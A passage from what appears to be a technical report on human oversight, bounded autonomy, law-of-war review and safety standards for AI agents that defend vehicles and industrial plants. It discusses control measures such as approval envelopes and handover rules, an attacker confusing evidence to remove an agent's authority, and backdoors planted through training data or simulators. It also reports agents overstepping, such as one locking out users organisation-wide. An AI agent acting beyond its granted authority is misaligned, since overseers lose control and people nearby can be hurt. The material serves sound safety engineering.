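One remedy is to slow the vehicle down. At 1 metre per second, it has almost 20 seconds before it must brake. If this raises the operator's chance of responding in time to 90%, the intervention probability becomes 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. But a three-kilometre journey would take 50 minutes instead of ten, so it makes more sense to slow down only near known drops or after an early sign of an attack. Lohn and colleagues make a similar suggestion for networks, which a defender could slow down or switch to manual operation during an attack so that people can keep up.

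Another remedy is for an accountable person to authorise actions in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, proposes that this person set an "action envelope". It argues that requiring approval for every action taken at machine speed would be only for show, and that organisations would end up removing the requirement.

The envelope includes only actions that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. Stopping the casualty vehicle doesn't clearly meet that test, because the time the casualty loses can't be recovered. The commander would have to authorise it as an explicit exception, for example "stop if the position is in doubt and there is a drop within 30 metres". The authorisation should expire at the end of the mission, so that nobody relies on it later on different terrain.

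If an action is too dangerous to take without approval and approval cannot arrive in time, the team can remove it from the agent's authority. Kang and colleagues do this after an invented incident in which an agent locks out users across an organisation. The agent can no longer revoke credentials organisation-wide by default, but it can still take milder measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity. Removing the agent's ability to stop the casualty vehicle is a poor choice unless a separate automatic limit can stop the vehicle instead.

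The remedies can also be combined. The agent can stop the vehicle under advance authorisation and then ask for approval to reset the navigation unit. The operator then has minutes rather than seconds to decide, provided the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe.

### How much to leave to the agent

Ghanem would keep human approval for high-impact actions and start by automating passive, reversible ones, such as extra logging. He argues that nobody can delegate responsibility to a model, so a site should record who is responsible and accountable for each class of action. People may also know things the agent doesn't, such as whether maintenance is under way. In interim advice from August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organisations to keep human oversight of AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

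The main objection to requiring human approval is the delay. Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while official procedures take minutes or longer. Ghanem's simulated attack unfolded over hours, so waiting for approval would have done little harm there. He also makes an exception for high-impact actions that someone has "pre-authorised for a specific emergency". The disagreement is therefore partly about how many emergencies should qualify for pre-authorisation.

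Lohn and colleagues favour letting agents act autonomously within bounds. After interviewing 23 experts, they recommended that policymakers set targets for an agent's capability and trustworthiness, matched to the risk of the decisions it may make. The bounds could change with the threat, like the US military's DEFCON alert levels, and some actions might always need human involvement. Anna Knack and Ant Burke, who co-wrote the report, followed it with a 2024 briefing on authorised bounds for autonomous agents. Finner and colleagues say the institute's work soundly defines levels of autonomy such as task autonomy and conditional autonomy.

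Yazdinejad and colleagues turn the bounds into a rule. The agent must hand over to a person if

t > T or confidence < τ_C or risk > τ_R or externality > τ_X

Here t is presumably how long the agent has been acting alone, and externality is the effect on people and systems outside the operator's control. T and the τ values are limits that operators and regulators would set. In the paper's grid example, the agent may isolate parts of the network but needs human authorisation to change the settings of protection relays.

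An attacker can exploit this rule by making the evidence confusing, which can lower the agent's confidence and remove its authority when the vehicle needs it most. If the operator then has only a 27% chance of answering in time, handing over the decision does not protect the vehicle. Yazdinejad and colleagues let the system switch to a safe mode with reduced authority instead of asking the operator. On the casualty vehicle, the agent would still need permission to stop in that mode.

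Agents with better evidence would hand fewer decisions to people. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) pairs a policy that looks for threats with a more cautious one that challenges it. The agent acts or asks a person based partly on a score that combines explanation quality, evidence strength and agreement between the two policies. On a public dataset of network attacks, the false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. These figures measure detection, so they provide little evidence of how well people decide the cases they receive.

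Finner and colleagues go furthest, with their principle that a system should be "as autonomous as possible" within its owner's appetite for risk. They compare a central security team to slow, deliberate thinking and local software to a quick reaction. During an incident, the team may face hundreds of decisions, which is a good reason to let local software handle some of them. They describe three levels:

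- *Low.* The system mainly keeps logs and takes no action that could interfere with operations.
- *Medium.* It makes some limited changes itself and asks for approval for several others.
- *High.* It can make high-stakes decisions without human intervention.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capabilities, so a more capable agent doesn't have to receive more authority. The owner's risk tolerance is also a poor guide when an action could hurt someone who has not agreed to the owner's limits, such as a medic standing behind a vehicle.

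Bounded autonomy seems the best fit for the casualty vehicle, as long as the team bases the bounds on how quickly the operator can really respond. A water plant with a staffed control room and a slow process can require prior approval for many more actions.

### How well people supervise agents

Much of the evidence on supervision is expert judgement. Several experts interviewed by Lohn and colleagues warned that cyber operations may move too fast for people. But the report also notes that large file transfers take time and that attackers may go slowly to avoid detection, so people still have time to make some decisions. In Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range study, people handled false alarms better than the agents did, but the attacks lasted two hours.

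Human approval is much less useful when most requests are false alarms. Fewer than 1% of alerts from the detector in the hazard analysis were real. An operator who rejected every request based on those alerts would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every attack. Ghanem lists alert volume and analyst fatigue among the defenders' problems, and observes that operators usually reject adaptive defences for being noisy rather than ineffective.

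A reliable agent creates the opposite problem, over-trust. If 98 of every 100 requests are correct, an operator who approves all 100 without checking them is right 98% of the time but prevents neither of the two mistakes. The approval log would look the same if the operator had studied every request and missed those two.

The team can test whether operators are checking requests by planting wrong ones in exercises and counting how many the operators reject. If they reject 60%, the chance of stopping a wrong action near the drop falls from 0.27 to 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.16. The true chance may be even lower, because people tend to pay more attention when they know they are in an exercise.

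Operators, like the soldiers Kott describes, may also lack security training. Kang and colleagues write that "a dashboard is not oversight" unless a qualified person can understand the action and override it in time. Their interface would show the affected assets, the uncertainty, the likely consequences and whether the action can be rolled back.

The casualty vehicle's operator knows about the ground, the enemy and the patient, so the agent should ask about those. For example, the operator can answer "The position may be false. Can the vehicle wait here for 40 seconds?" If the agent asks for approval to isolate a module identified only by its network address, the operator is likely to guess.

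A security specialist should judge whether the alert is real. Kang and colleagues require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities, customer services or several organisations at once. A second approver may catch more mistakes but also adds delay. If the operator and a specialist share a link and each independently has a 30% chance of responding within 4 seconds, the chance that both respond in time is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.08. Dual approval is therefore better suited to a parked vehicle.

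Current designs seem to require human approval more often for the agents that have less time to wait for it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that attacking agents mostly operate without human approval, while defending agents are much more likely to keep an approval step. An attacker can usually choose when to act, so waiting for approval hinders an attacking agent less. Attacking agents probably skip approval because many of them run in isolated test environments, where a mistake does little damage. That reason doesn't apply to live machinery, so attacks on it should still need approval.

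### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on human control of autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, March 2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

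The 2023 text excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The directive therefore covers a missile that selects and destroys a transformer, but not an attacking agent that wrecks the same transformer. It doesn't cover the casualty vehicle, because the vehicle is unarmed. It does cover an armed vehicle, and if that vehicle's defending agent could restart the weapon controls, reviewers would presumably have to consider the agent too.

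The exclusion may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared. Anyone relying on the exclusion should check the current edition.

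CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it. That could bring more software under the directive, but cyber agents would stay outside it while the exclusion remained. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

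### Legal review of a cyber weapon

The use of a cyber agent outside the directive must still comply with the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

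Reviewers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The last question is the hardest for an attacking agent. An agent that spreads by itself and stops every pump controller it finds would probably fail on that question, because its users could not confine it to military pumps.

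Reviewers need test evidence on how the agent identifies equipment, what makes it stop, and what it does on an unfamiliar network. Their conclusion applies only to the version they examined, so they should review the agent again if retraining gives it new actions or changes how it selects targets. Passing a review doesn't make every use of the agent lawful, so a commander still has to judge each operation.

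### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Many of the rules that protect civilians apply specifically to attacks, which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of legal experts' account of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines such an operation as an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

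Overheating a transformer until it burns is an attack, but reading a PLC's settings is not. Opening a dam's gates and flooding a village is also an attack, even if every computer at the dam still works.

Experts disagree about how to classify a temporary loss of function, such as when an agent stops a pump for an hour without damaging it. Most of the Tallinn experts would count a loss of function as damage only if restoring it required replacing physical components. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the broader view that an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict is an attack.

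If the operation is an attack, its planners must direct it at a military objective and do what is feasible to verify the target. They may not proceed if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. An agent that finds an unidentified pump therefore has to wait until someone knows what the pump does. If the commander cannot reach the agent to call it off, the agent needs narrower authority and its own conditions for stopping.

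Water plants have additional protection. Article 54 prohibits rendering drinking-water installations useless in order to deny civilians their water. An operation with that purpose can be unlawful even if it causes no physical damage.

Because the definition of an attack includes acts "in defence", a defending agent that strikes back and damages the enemy's machinery may be carrying out an attack. Resetting the navigation unit of its own vehicle is not an attack, because the vehicle does not belong to the adversary. If the reset injures a medic, that is a matter of safety and liability.

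*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) examines the separate legal question of whether a state may use force in the first place, along with self-defence, intervention and sovereignty. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that automatically isolating a substation, even in defence, could disrupt a neighbouring country's grid and look hostile. They propose that grid operators on both sides of a border agree beforehand on which automatic actions are acceptable and notify each other when one occurs.

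## Which standards apply and where they fall short

No single standard covers a cyber agent with authority over machinery. Committees wrote the relevant documents with other subjects in mind, such as emergency shutdown systems, network security, self-driving cars and military equipment.

| Purpose | Document | What it covers | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | 2010; third edition close to publication |
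| Functional safety | IEC 61511 | Safety instrumented systems in process plants | Main part from 2016 |
| Functional safety | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or near safety functions | 2024; a report without binding requirements |
| Industrial security | IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | A series; system requirements from 2013, risk assessment from 2020 |
| Industrial security | NIST SP 800-82 | Advice on securing OT | Revision 3, 2023 |
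| Road vehicles | ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough | 2022 |
| Road vehicles | ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life | 2021 |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles | 2024; a specification that may become a full standard |
| Autonomous products | UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles without a human driver | Third edition, 2023 |
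| Aircraft | DO-326A | Protecting airworthiness from deliberate electronic interference | 2014 |
| Defence | MIL-STD-882E | Safety of US military systems | 2012, amended in 2023 |
| Defence | JSP 936 | AI in the UK Ministry of Defence | Part 1, 2024 |
| AI in OT | *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in OT* | Advice to infrastructure owners | December 2025; voluntary |
| AI agents | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Security of language-model agents | Spring 2026; voluntary |

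Standards bodies replace these documents at different times, and contracts often name an older edition, so the assessor should confirm which edition applies before relying on any of them.

### Safety integrity levels

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines functional safety as the safety that active electronic systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such systems, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. Plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to combine certified products into a working safety system.

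Both standards assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each safety function, such as cutting a pump's power when the tank is nearly full. If the function has to act less than once a year, the level limits the average probability that the function fails when needed. If it acts more often, or continuously, the level limits its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
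|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The interlock in the hazard analysis, which failed to block one reset in 100, would fall in the SIL 1 range, just short of SIL 2. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for hardware, programming, tools and working practices, because failure rates do not capture all kinds of design error.

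A defending agent can make an interlock less effective without damaging it. The expected number of accidental resets per year is the number of requests the agent makes while the vehicle is moving, multiplied by the probability that the interlock fails on any one request. With one such request a year, the interlock lets a reset through about once a century. If a confused agent makes 50 requests a year, one gets through about every two years. At that rate, the team would also have to reassess the interlock using the hourly limits. Safety engineers usually estimate the number of demands on an interlock from equipment faults, but an attacker who can trigger the agent has some control over that number.

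### AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes AI among the techniques it lists for designing safety software. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that AI for fault correction is "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. The same applies to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges the system while it runs. *AI at work* (2021) reports that at SIL 1 the standard neither recommends AI fault correction nor advises against it.

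This edition lets a team use a technique that is "not recommended" if the team documents its reasons and the assessor agrees, though few teams would want to rely on this exception for a brake controller. Lundteigen's statement that the edition does not permit AI is therefore slightly too strong.

The restriction fits a defending agent well. Braband and Schäbe distinguish AI that corrects faults from AI that is a normal feature of a control system. An agent that resets a controller that an intruder has altered is correcting a fault, and one that isolates a module and switches to a substitute is reconfiguring the system. Braband and Schäbe warn that such uses would make the control system unpredictable.

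One proposal is to treat an AI system's errors as random failures and give them part of the permitted failure rate. Suppose a SIL 2 function may have at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the team allows the agent a tenth of that. An agent that makes ten decisions a second, as in the convoy simulation, makes 36,000 an hour. To stay within its share, it could make only one dangerous decision in 360 billion.

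A good service record is no easier to obtain. Braband and Schäbe put the failure-free operation needed at 3 million hours for safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. For a single vehicle, that is about 340 and 34,000 years of continuous operation. Retraining the agent would presumably restart the count. Claiming a SIL for the shield and none for the agent is much more realistic.

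The third edition will change less than one might hope. IEC (2026), the standard's publisher, lists it as still in development after voting closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Part 1 now mentions AI, human factors and security, but it limits related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers elsewhere for guidance. According to IEC, the software part adds requirements for repeating tests after a change, as well as separate guidance on data-driven systems. The summary of changes does not mention the two "not recommended" entries.

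The status of IEC 61511 is less clear. IEC issued a combined set of all the standard's parts in June 2026, but Lundteigen's July 2026 text still uses the 2016 edition of the main part.

### Where an agent fits among the AI classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a more useful way to classify an agent. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It divides AI technology into three classes:

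- *Class I:* engineers can develop and review it using existing safety standards.
- *Class II:* existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- *Class III:* no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

A small trained policy that chooses among the casualty vehicle's six actions might qualify as class II. A language model that writes its own commands probably belongs in class III for now.

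The report also classifies how a system uses AI. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, strict separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function.

Relying on the agent to stop the casualty vehicle before a drop is a level A use. Requesting a brake reset through the shield looks like level C, because each request puts a demand on the shield. Analysing copied logs on a separate computer could be level D.

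This classification determines whether an agent may keep learning in service. The example scheme allows this only at level D and restricts learning to development at levels A to C. The NATO architecture's agent, which updates its knowledge as it works, would therefore need strict separation from every safety function, which is hard if its job includes resetting controllers.

In 2025 BSI, the British standards body, published a draft of IEC 61508 for comment. The draft covers class I software, but it covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new set of specifications for AI and functional safety. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of that set will include requirements for conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The casualty vehicle's shield is one such function. ISO/IEC closed the voting and comment period on a volume of examples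 in April 2026.

### Security levels for control networks

Under IEC 62443, a team divides a control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. It then chooses a target security level for each. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels are separate from safety integrity levels (SILs), though the two are easy to confuse. A SIL 3 shutdown system may have hardly any protection against an intruder.

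The standard's most important rule for a defending agent is that security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. Essential functions include safety functions and the operators' ability to see and control the process. The standard gives no method for comparing the risk of three seconds without brakes with the risk of leaving an intruder in the brake controller for three more seconds.

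NIST's guide adapts general federal security controls to OT and gives similar warnings about safety and availability. Ghanem argues that such documents remain an essential baseline, but that organisations apply them at intervals and get little help from them during an attack, for example when deciding whether isolating a suspicious device would be riskier than leaving it connected.

IEC 61508 covers functional safety but is weak on security. It requires engineers to consider malicious action in the hazard and risk analysis, but otherwise leaves security to IEC 62443. It refers readers to IEC TR 63069 for guidance on coordinating the two standards.

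### Vehicles, aircraft and military systems

ISO 21448 deals with accidents in which nothing breaks, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. The convoy agent's failure was similar when it disconnected a distance sensor instead of the attacker's GPS module. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

The division between ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 is awkward for an agent that defends a vehicle. If sensor noise causes a false alarm and the agent cuts off the brakes, the team would look to ISO 21448. If an attacker forges the same alarm, the case falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The vehicle loses its brakes either way, so the team should analyse both cases together.

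Under ISO/SAE 21434, teams rate the damage an attack could do to safety, finances, operations and privacy. They could rate the agent's responses in the same four categories, although the standard concentrates on damage from attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI that affects vehicle safety, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Braband and Schäbe note that the 2019 draft of UL 4600 covered what to argue but not how. DO-326A is roughly the aircraft equivalent of ISO/SAE 21434 and also starts from the attacker's actions.

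An army can adopt these civilian standards for its casualty vehicle, but military standards are a more natural starting point. MIL-STD-882E grades software by the severity of the worst accident it could cause and by how much control it has. Software gets the strictest grade if it could cause a death and no person or other system could intervene. Developers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

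Analysing code reveals little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. If the agent can only request a reset, and independent safeguards can stop it, the software falls into a lower control category and the grade drops by one step.

JSP 936 applies to AI throughout the UK Ministry of Defence, so it covers both attacking and defending agents, unlike the US directive on autonomous weapons. It sets rules for governance and responsibility but leaves the engineering limits to each project.

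### Official guidance on AI agents

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is the closest match in subject because it covers AI agents in OT. It tells owners to understand AI's risks, check that they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and provide oversight and failsafes. The risks it lists include models that become less accurate when a production process changes and operators who forget how to run equipment by hand.

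The agencies group AI uses by the levels of the Purdue model, which arranges a site's equipment from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They mention autonomous defence at levels 4 and 5, but an agent that resets a controller acts at level 1, where a mistake affects the machinery almost immediately.

The broader 2026 guidance on agents covers critical infrastructure, including the defence sector, according to NSA (2026). CISA (2026) lists excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability among the concerns. The guidance's advice on tool lists and approvals helps with the agent's permissions, but the owner still has to work out the physical limits, such as how long a particular pump can run without its controller.

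### European product law

Four EU laws matter most for an agent that a company sells or uses in Europe.

| Law | What it means for the agent | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Strict requirements for high-risk AI, including safety components in water and energy supply | Originally August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for AI in regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious interference; some self-learning safety components need outside assessment | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
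| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must handle security flaws in connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | People injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027 for infrastructure and August 2028 for regulated products. A supplier should check the amended text before planning around the original or the proposed dates.

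The AI Act's introductory text states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The supplier of an agent that defends a water plant could therefore argue that the agent is not high-risk, even if it can stop a pump. This argument is weaker if the plant also relies on the agent to keep the physical process safe. The Act does not cover AI made exclusively for military use, so the casualty vehicle is outside it.

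### Resetting the brake controller

Suppose an intruder alters the brake controller's software while the casualty vehicle is moving, and the agent plans to reset the controller. A security engineer applying IEC 62443 wants the controller back in a known, secure state. A safety engineer applying IEC 61508 wants the braking function to stay available. The rule protecting essential functions supports the safety engineer's position, as does the vehicle's own rule that it must stop before the reset.

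That settles the order of the actions but not how soon to take them. Driving on to a better stopping place is also dangerous if the intruder could disable the brakes at any moment. The standards leave the team to decide how long to wait, based on its hazard analysis and the physical situation.

A second conflict arises when the controller restarts. The security engineer wants the newest software, because the old version let the intruder in, but the safety engineer wants the version that passed the safety assessment. Lundteigen notes that even a changed set point may require engineers to revise the earlier hazard analysis, so nobody should install an unassessed patch halfway through a mission. The vehicle could restart with the assessed version while the gateway blocks the intruder's route. It would be better to assess urgent patches quickly at the base, so that the vehicle already carries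 a safe and up-to-date copy.

Authentication causes a third problem. The shield accepts a reset only with the operator's approval, but the operator's certificate may have expired. Accepting an expired certificate would help an attacker, while rejecting it leaves the brake controller infected. Here the vehicle can refuse the reset and stay parked, which satisfies both engineers but doesn't help the casualty. Before the vehicle leaves, the team should check that certificates will remain valid for the whole mission.

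### What no standard covers

Functional safety standards work best when engineers can specify a system's behaviour and analyse it in advance. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on showing that a system behaves deterministically and safely. In a learning system, training data replaces a detailed specification, and nobody can review the result line by line. The IET concludes that such systems need different safety arguments.

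Security standards require care with availability and safety, but they give little guidance on measuring the harm a defence might do. They have no equivalent of the safety integrity level for an agent's mistakes, such as a maximum rate of needless resets that leave a machine without brakes. A team could set its own limit and use the test without an attack to estimate the agent's rate.

Standards for AI governance tend to cover what happens before deployment. Kang and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not settle whether a particular action was within the agent's authority when it ran, or whether a qualified person could have stopped it. They want each command to be traceable to the exact versions of the model, prompt, policy and response plan that produced it. Otherwise, after an accident, investigators may know which agent issued a command, such as a brake reset, but not which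 version of the agent was running.

Existing standards cover attacking agents even less well. IEC 61508 starts with equipment that someone can examine for hazards, and most of the other standards are written for the people who build or operate the target. A general policy such as JSP 936 does not remove the difficulty of assessing hazards in an unknown target.

### Extending the old standards or writing a new one

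The case for extending existing standards is strongest where conventional engineering limits what the agent can do. A simple shield can be assessed under IEC 61508 like any other safety system. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, concluded that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that the accompanying guidance needed interpretation for AI. The annex to TR 5469 likewise treats most of the software techniques in IEC 61508 as applicable to AI. Important exceptions are formal proof, which is hardly possible for a whole AI system, and code checks, which do not suit trained models well.

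PLCs also offer a precedent. When they arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted them because software was harder to understand than relays, easier to change and prone to hidden faults. Lundteigen describes how industry worked together to address these concerns, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. PLCs now run safety functions all over the world. But the example also supports the view that existing standards are not enough, because industry needed a new standard, which took more than a decade.

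*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that engineers can hardly use fixed rules to assign a safety integrity level to machine learning and then select measures from a list. In its view, they should instead argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular system. This approach is more flexible, but it depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, so two assessors may disagree about the same agent.

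A short supplement to IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 would be more useful than a complete new standard, which seems unnecessary and would probably be out of date when published. The third edition of IEC 61508 will arrive about 17 years after the second, while developers may retrain an agent several times a year. The supplement could require a physical operating domain for every action, a maximum loss of each critical function, a limit on needless interventions, and tests with no attack under way.

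A system can still be approved without such a supplement. The IET notes that British practice allows developers to justify a system's safety from first principles where no standard exists. SecODD offers a starting point for the supplement. Its seven conditions include a versioned operating domain, independent testing, tamper-evident logs and rehearsed overrides. For a machine, the operating domain would also have to include the physical conditions it operates in.

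## Making the safety case and keeping it valid in service

A team that justifies its agent from first principles has to convince someone with the power to refuse it. Hazard tables, simulator logs and range reports don't establish on their own whether the casualty vehicle is safe enough to carry anyone. A safety case connects them to that decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the agent cannot reset the brake controller while the vehicle is moving". Evidence is what the team measured or calculated, such as the results of 500 attempted resets on a moving test vehicle. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, it might be that only the shield is connected to the reset input, so a request the shield blocks cannot reach the controller another way.

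A safety case needs an argument as well as test results, but teams can easily leave it out because good results look convincing on their own. For example, 500 refused resets prove little if a maintenance port also leads to the reset input. If the team writes down its assumption that no such port exists, someone can check it.

Engineers split the top claim into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. Dstl separates this evidence into verification, which compares the system with its specification, and validation, which compares it with what the user needs. An agent that resets navigation only at a standstill could pass verification but fail validation because it keeps leaving casualties in the open.

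### Two methods from York

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published two widely used methods for building a safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers a single learned component. It has six stages: define the component's role in the whole system's safety, write its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the safety argument.

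The data stage needs some adapting for a defending agent. AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning generates its own examples by acting in a simulator. The simulator, the simulated attackers and the reward therefore take the place of the data. The convoy agents' reward should fail a review at this stage because it ignored injuries.

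Dstl warns that a small malicious change to training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Someone who can edit the simulator could also create one, so the team should control and record every change to the simulator.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system and the environment it operates in. A team following it defines the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios, decides how the system can operate safely, and derives safety requirements. The team then justifies the design, deals with hazardous failures, plans for operation outside the intended context, and verifies the result. Planning for operation outside the intended context matters most for a cyber agent, because an attacker will try to push the agent outside it.

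The team could use SACE for the vehicle and AMLAS for the trained policy inside it. AMLAS is much harder to apply to a language model from an outside supplier, because the team can't inspect the training data or control the training. The safety case for an agent built on such a model has to rely more on separate limits.

### A short case for the casualty vehicle

The top claim might be that the vehicle with its defending agent is acceptably safe for the casualty, the medics and anyone nearby when driven at up to 25 km/h on surveyed tracks within three kilometres of the aid station. The people who will accept the risk have to define "acceptably". They might allow the agent to cause at most one injury in 10,000 missions, and also require fewer injuries overall than with the agent switched off.

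| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| *Hazards:* the team has found the ways in which the agent could injure someone by acting or failing to act | STPA tables, fault and event trees, and operators' reasons for rejecting advice during an advisory trial | Nobody can prove that the list is complete |
| *Limits:* the agent cannot carry out a forbidden action, even if an intruder controls it | Tests of every combination of the shield's conditions, inspection of the wiring, and attacks on the shield by an outside team | The shield depends on a medic's word that nobody is within 10 metres |
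| *Benefit:* within those limits, the agent prevents more harm than it causes | Missions with and without the agent and the attack, in simulation and on the range | A real attacker may behave unlike any attacker in the tests |
| *Service:* the team will notice when the case stops being valid, and can withdraw the agent's authority in time | Results from monitoring, log checks, and rehearsals of rollback and halting | The radio link may fail just when someone needs to withdraw authority |

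If the team knows the hazards and the limits block the actions that lead to them, most of the agent's dangerous commands cannot reach the machinery. The limits cannot make the agent act when it should, so the case also needs the claim about benefit. It needs the claim about service because the claims about hazards, limits and benefit can become false after deployment.

A doubt the team cannot resolve should change the decision. Suppose that in two of 50 attempts during an exercise, medics confirm that an area is clear without looking. The team could add a check by the laser scanner, or ban brake resets until the vehicle is back at base. More testing will never fully remove the doubt about real attackers, so the person who signs the case has to accept it or narrow the approval, for example by allowing only logging and short blocks for the first three months. Refusing the agent altogether also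 carries a risk, because the vehicle then travels without the defence.

For an attacking agent in an authorised test, the top claim would be that no command the agent can send will injure anyone. The evidence comes mainly from the site's isolation and interlocks, and the case expires when the test ends.

### What clean trials prove

Tests alone give surprisingly weak support to a claim that accidents are rare. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

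(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures, 300 trials therefore support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and 30,000 trials support a rate of at most one in 10,000. The simulator of the THeMIS, the tracked vehicle in the Norwegian study, needed one to two minutes per run, so 30,000 trials would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Fifty copies of the simulator could finish in a day, but fifty real vehicles would cost far more. At ten minutes per mission, one vehicle would need 5,000 hours, or almost seven months of nonstop driving, to complete 30,000 missions.

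One failure in the 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 10,000. The team would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the original figure.

An accident rate of one in 10,000 journeys may not be low enough either. Twenty vehicles making two journeys a day complete 14,600 journeys a year, so that rate would mean about one and a half accidents a year. Three hundred trials without an accident would be compatible with 146 accidents a year.

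### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions occur as often as they will in service. The overall failure rate is an average over those conditions:

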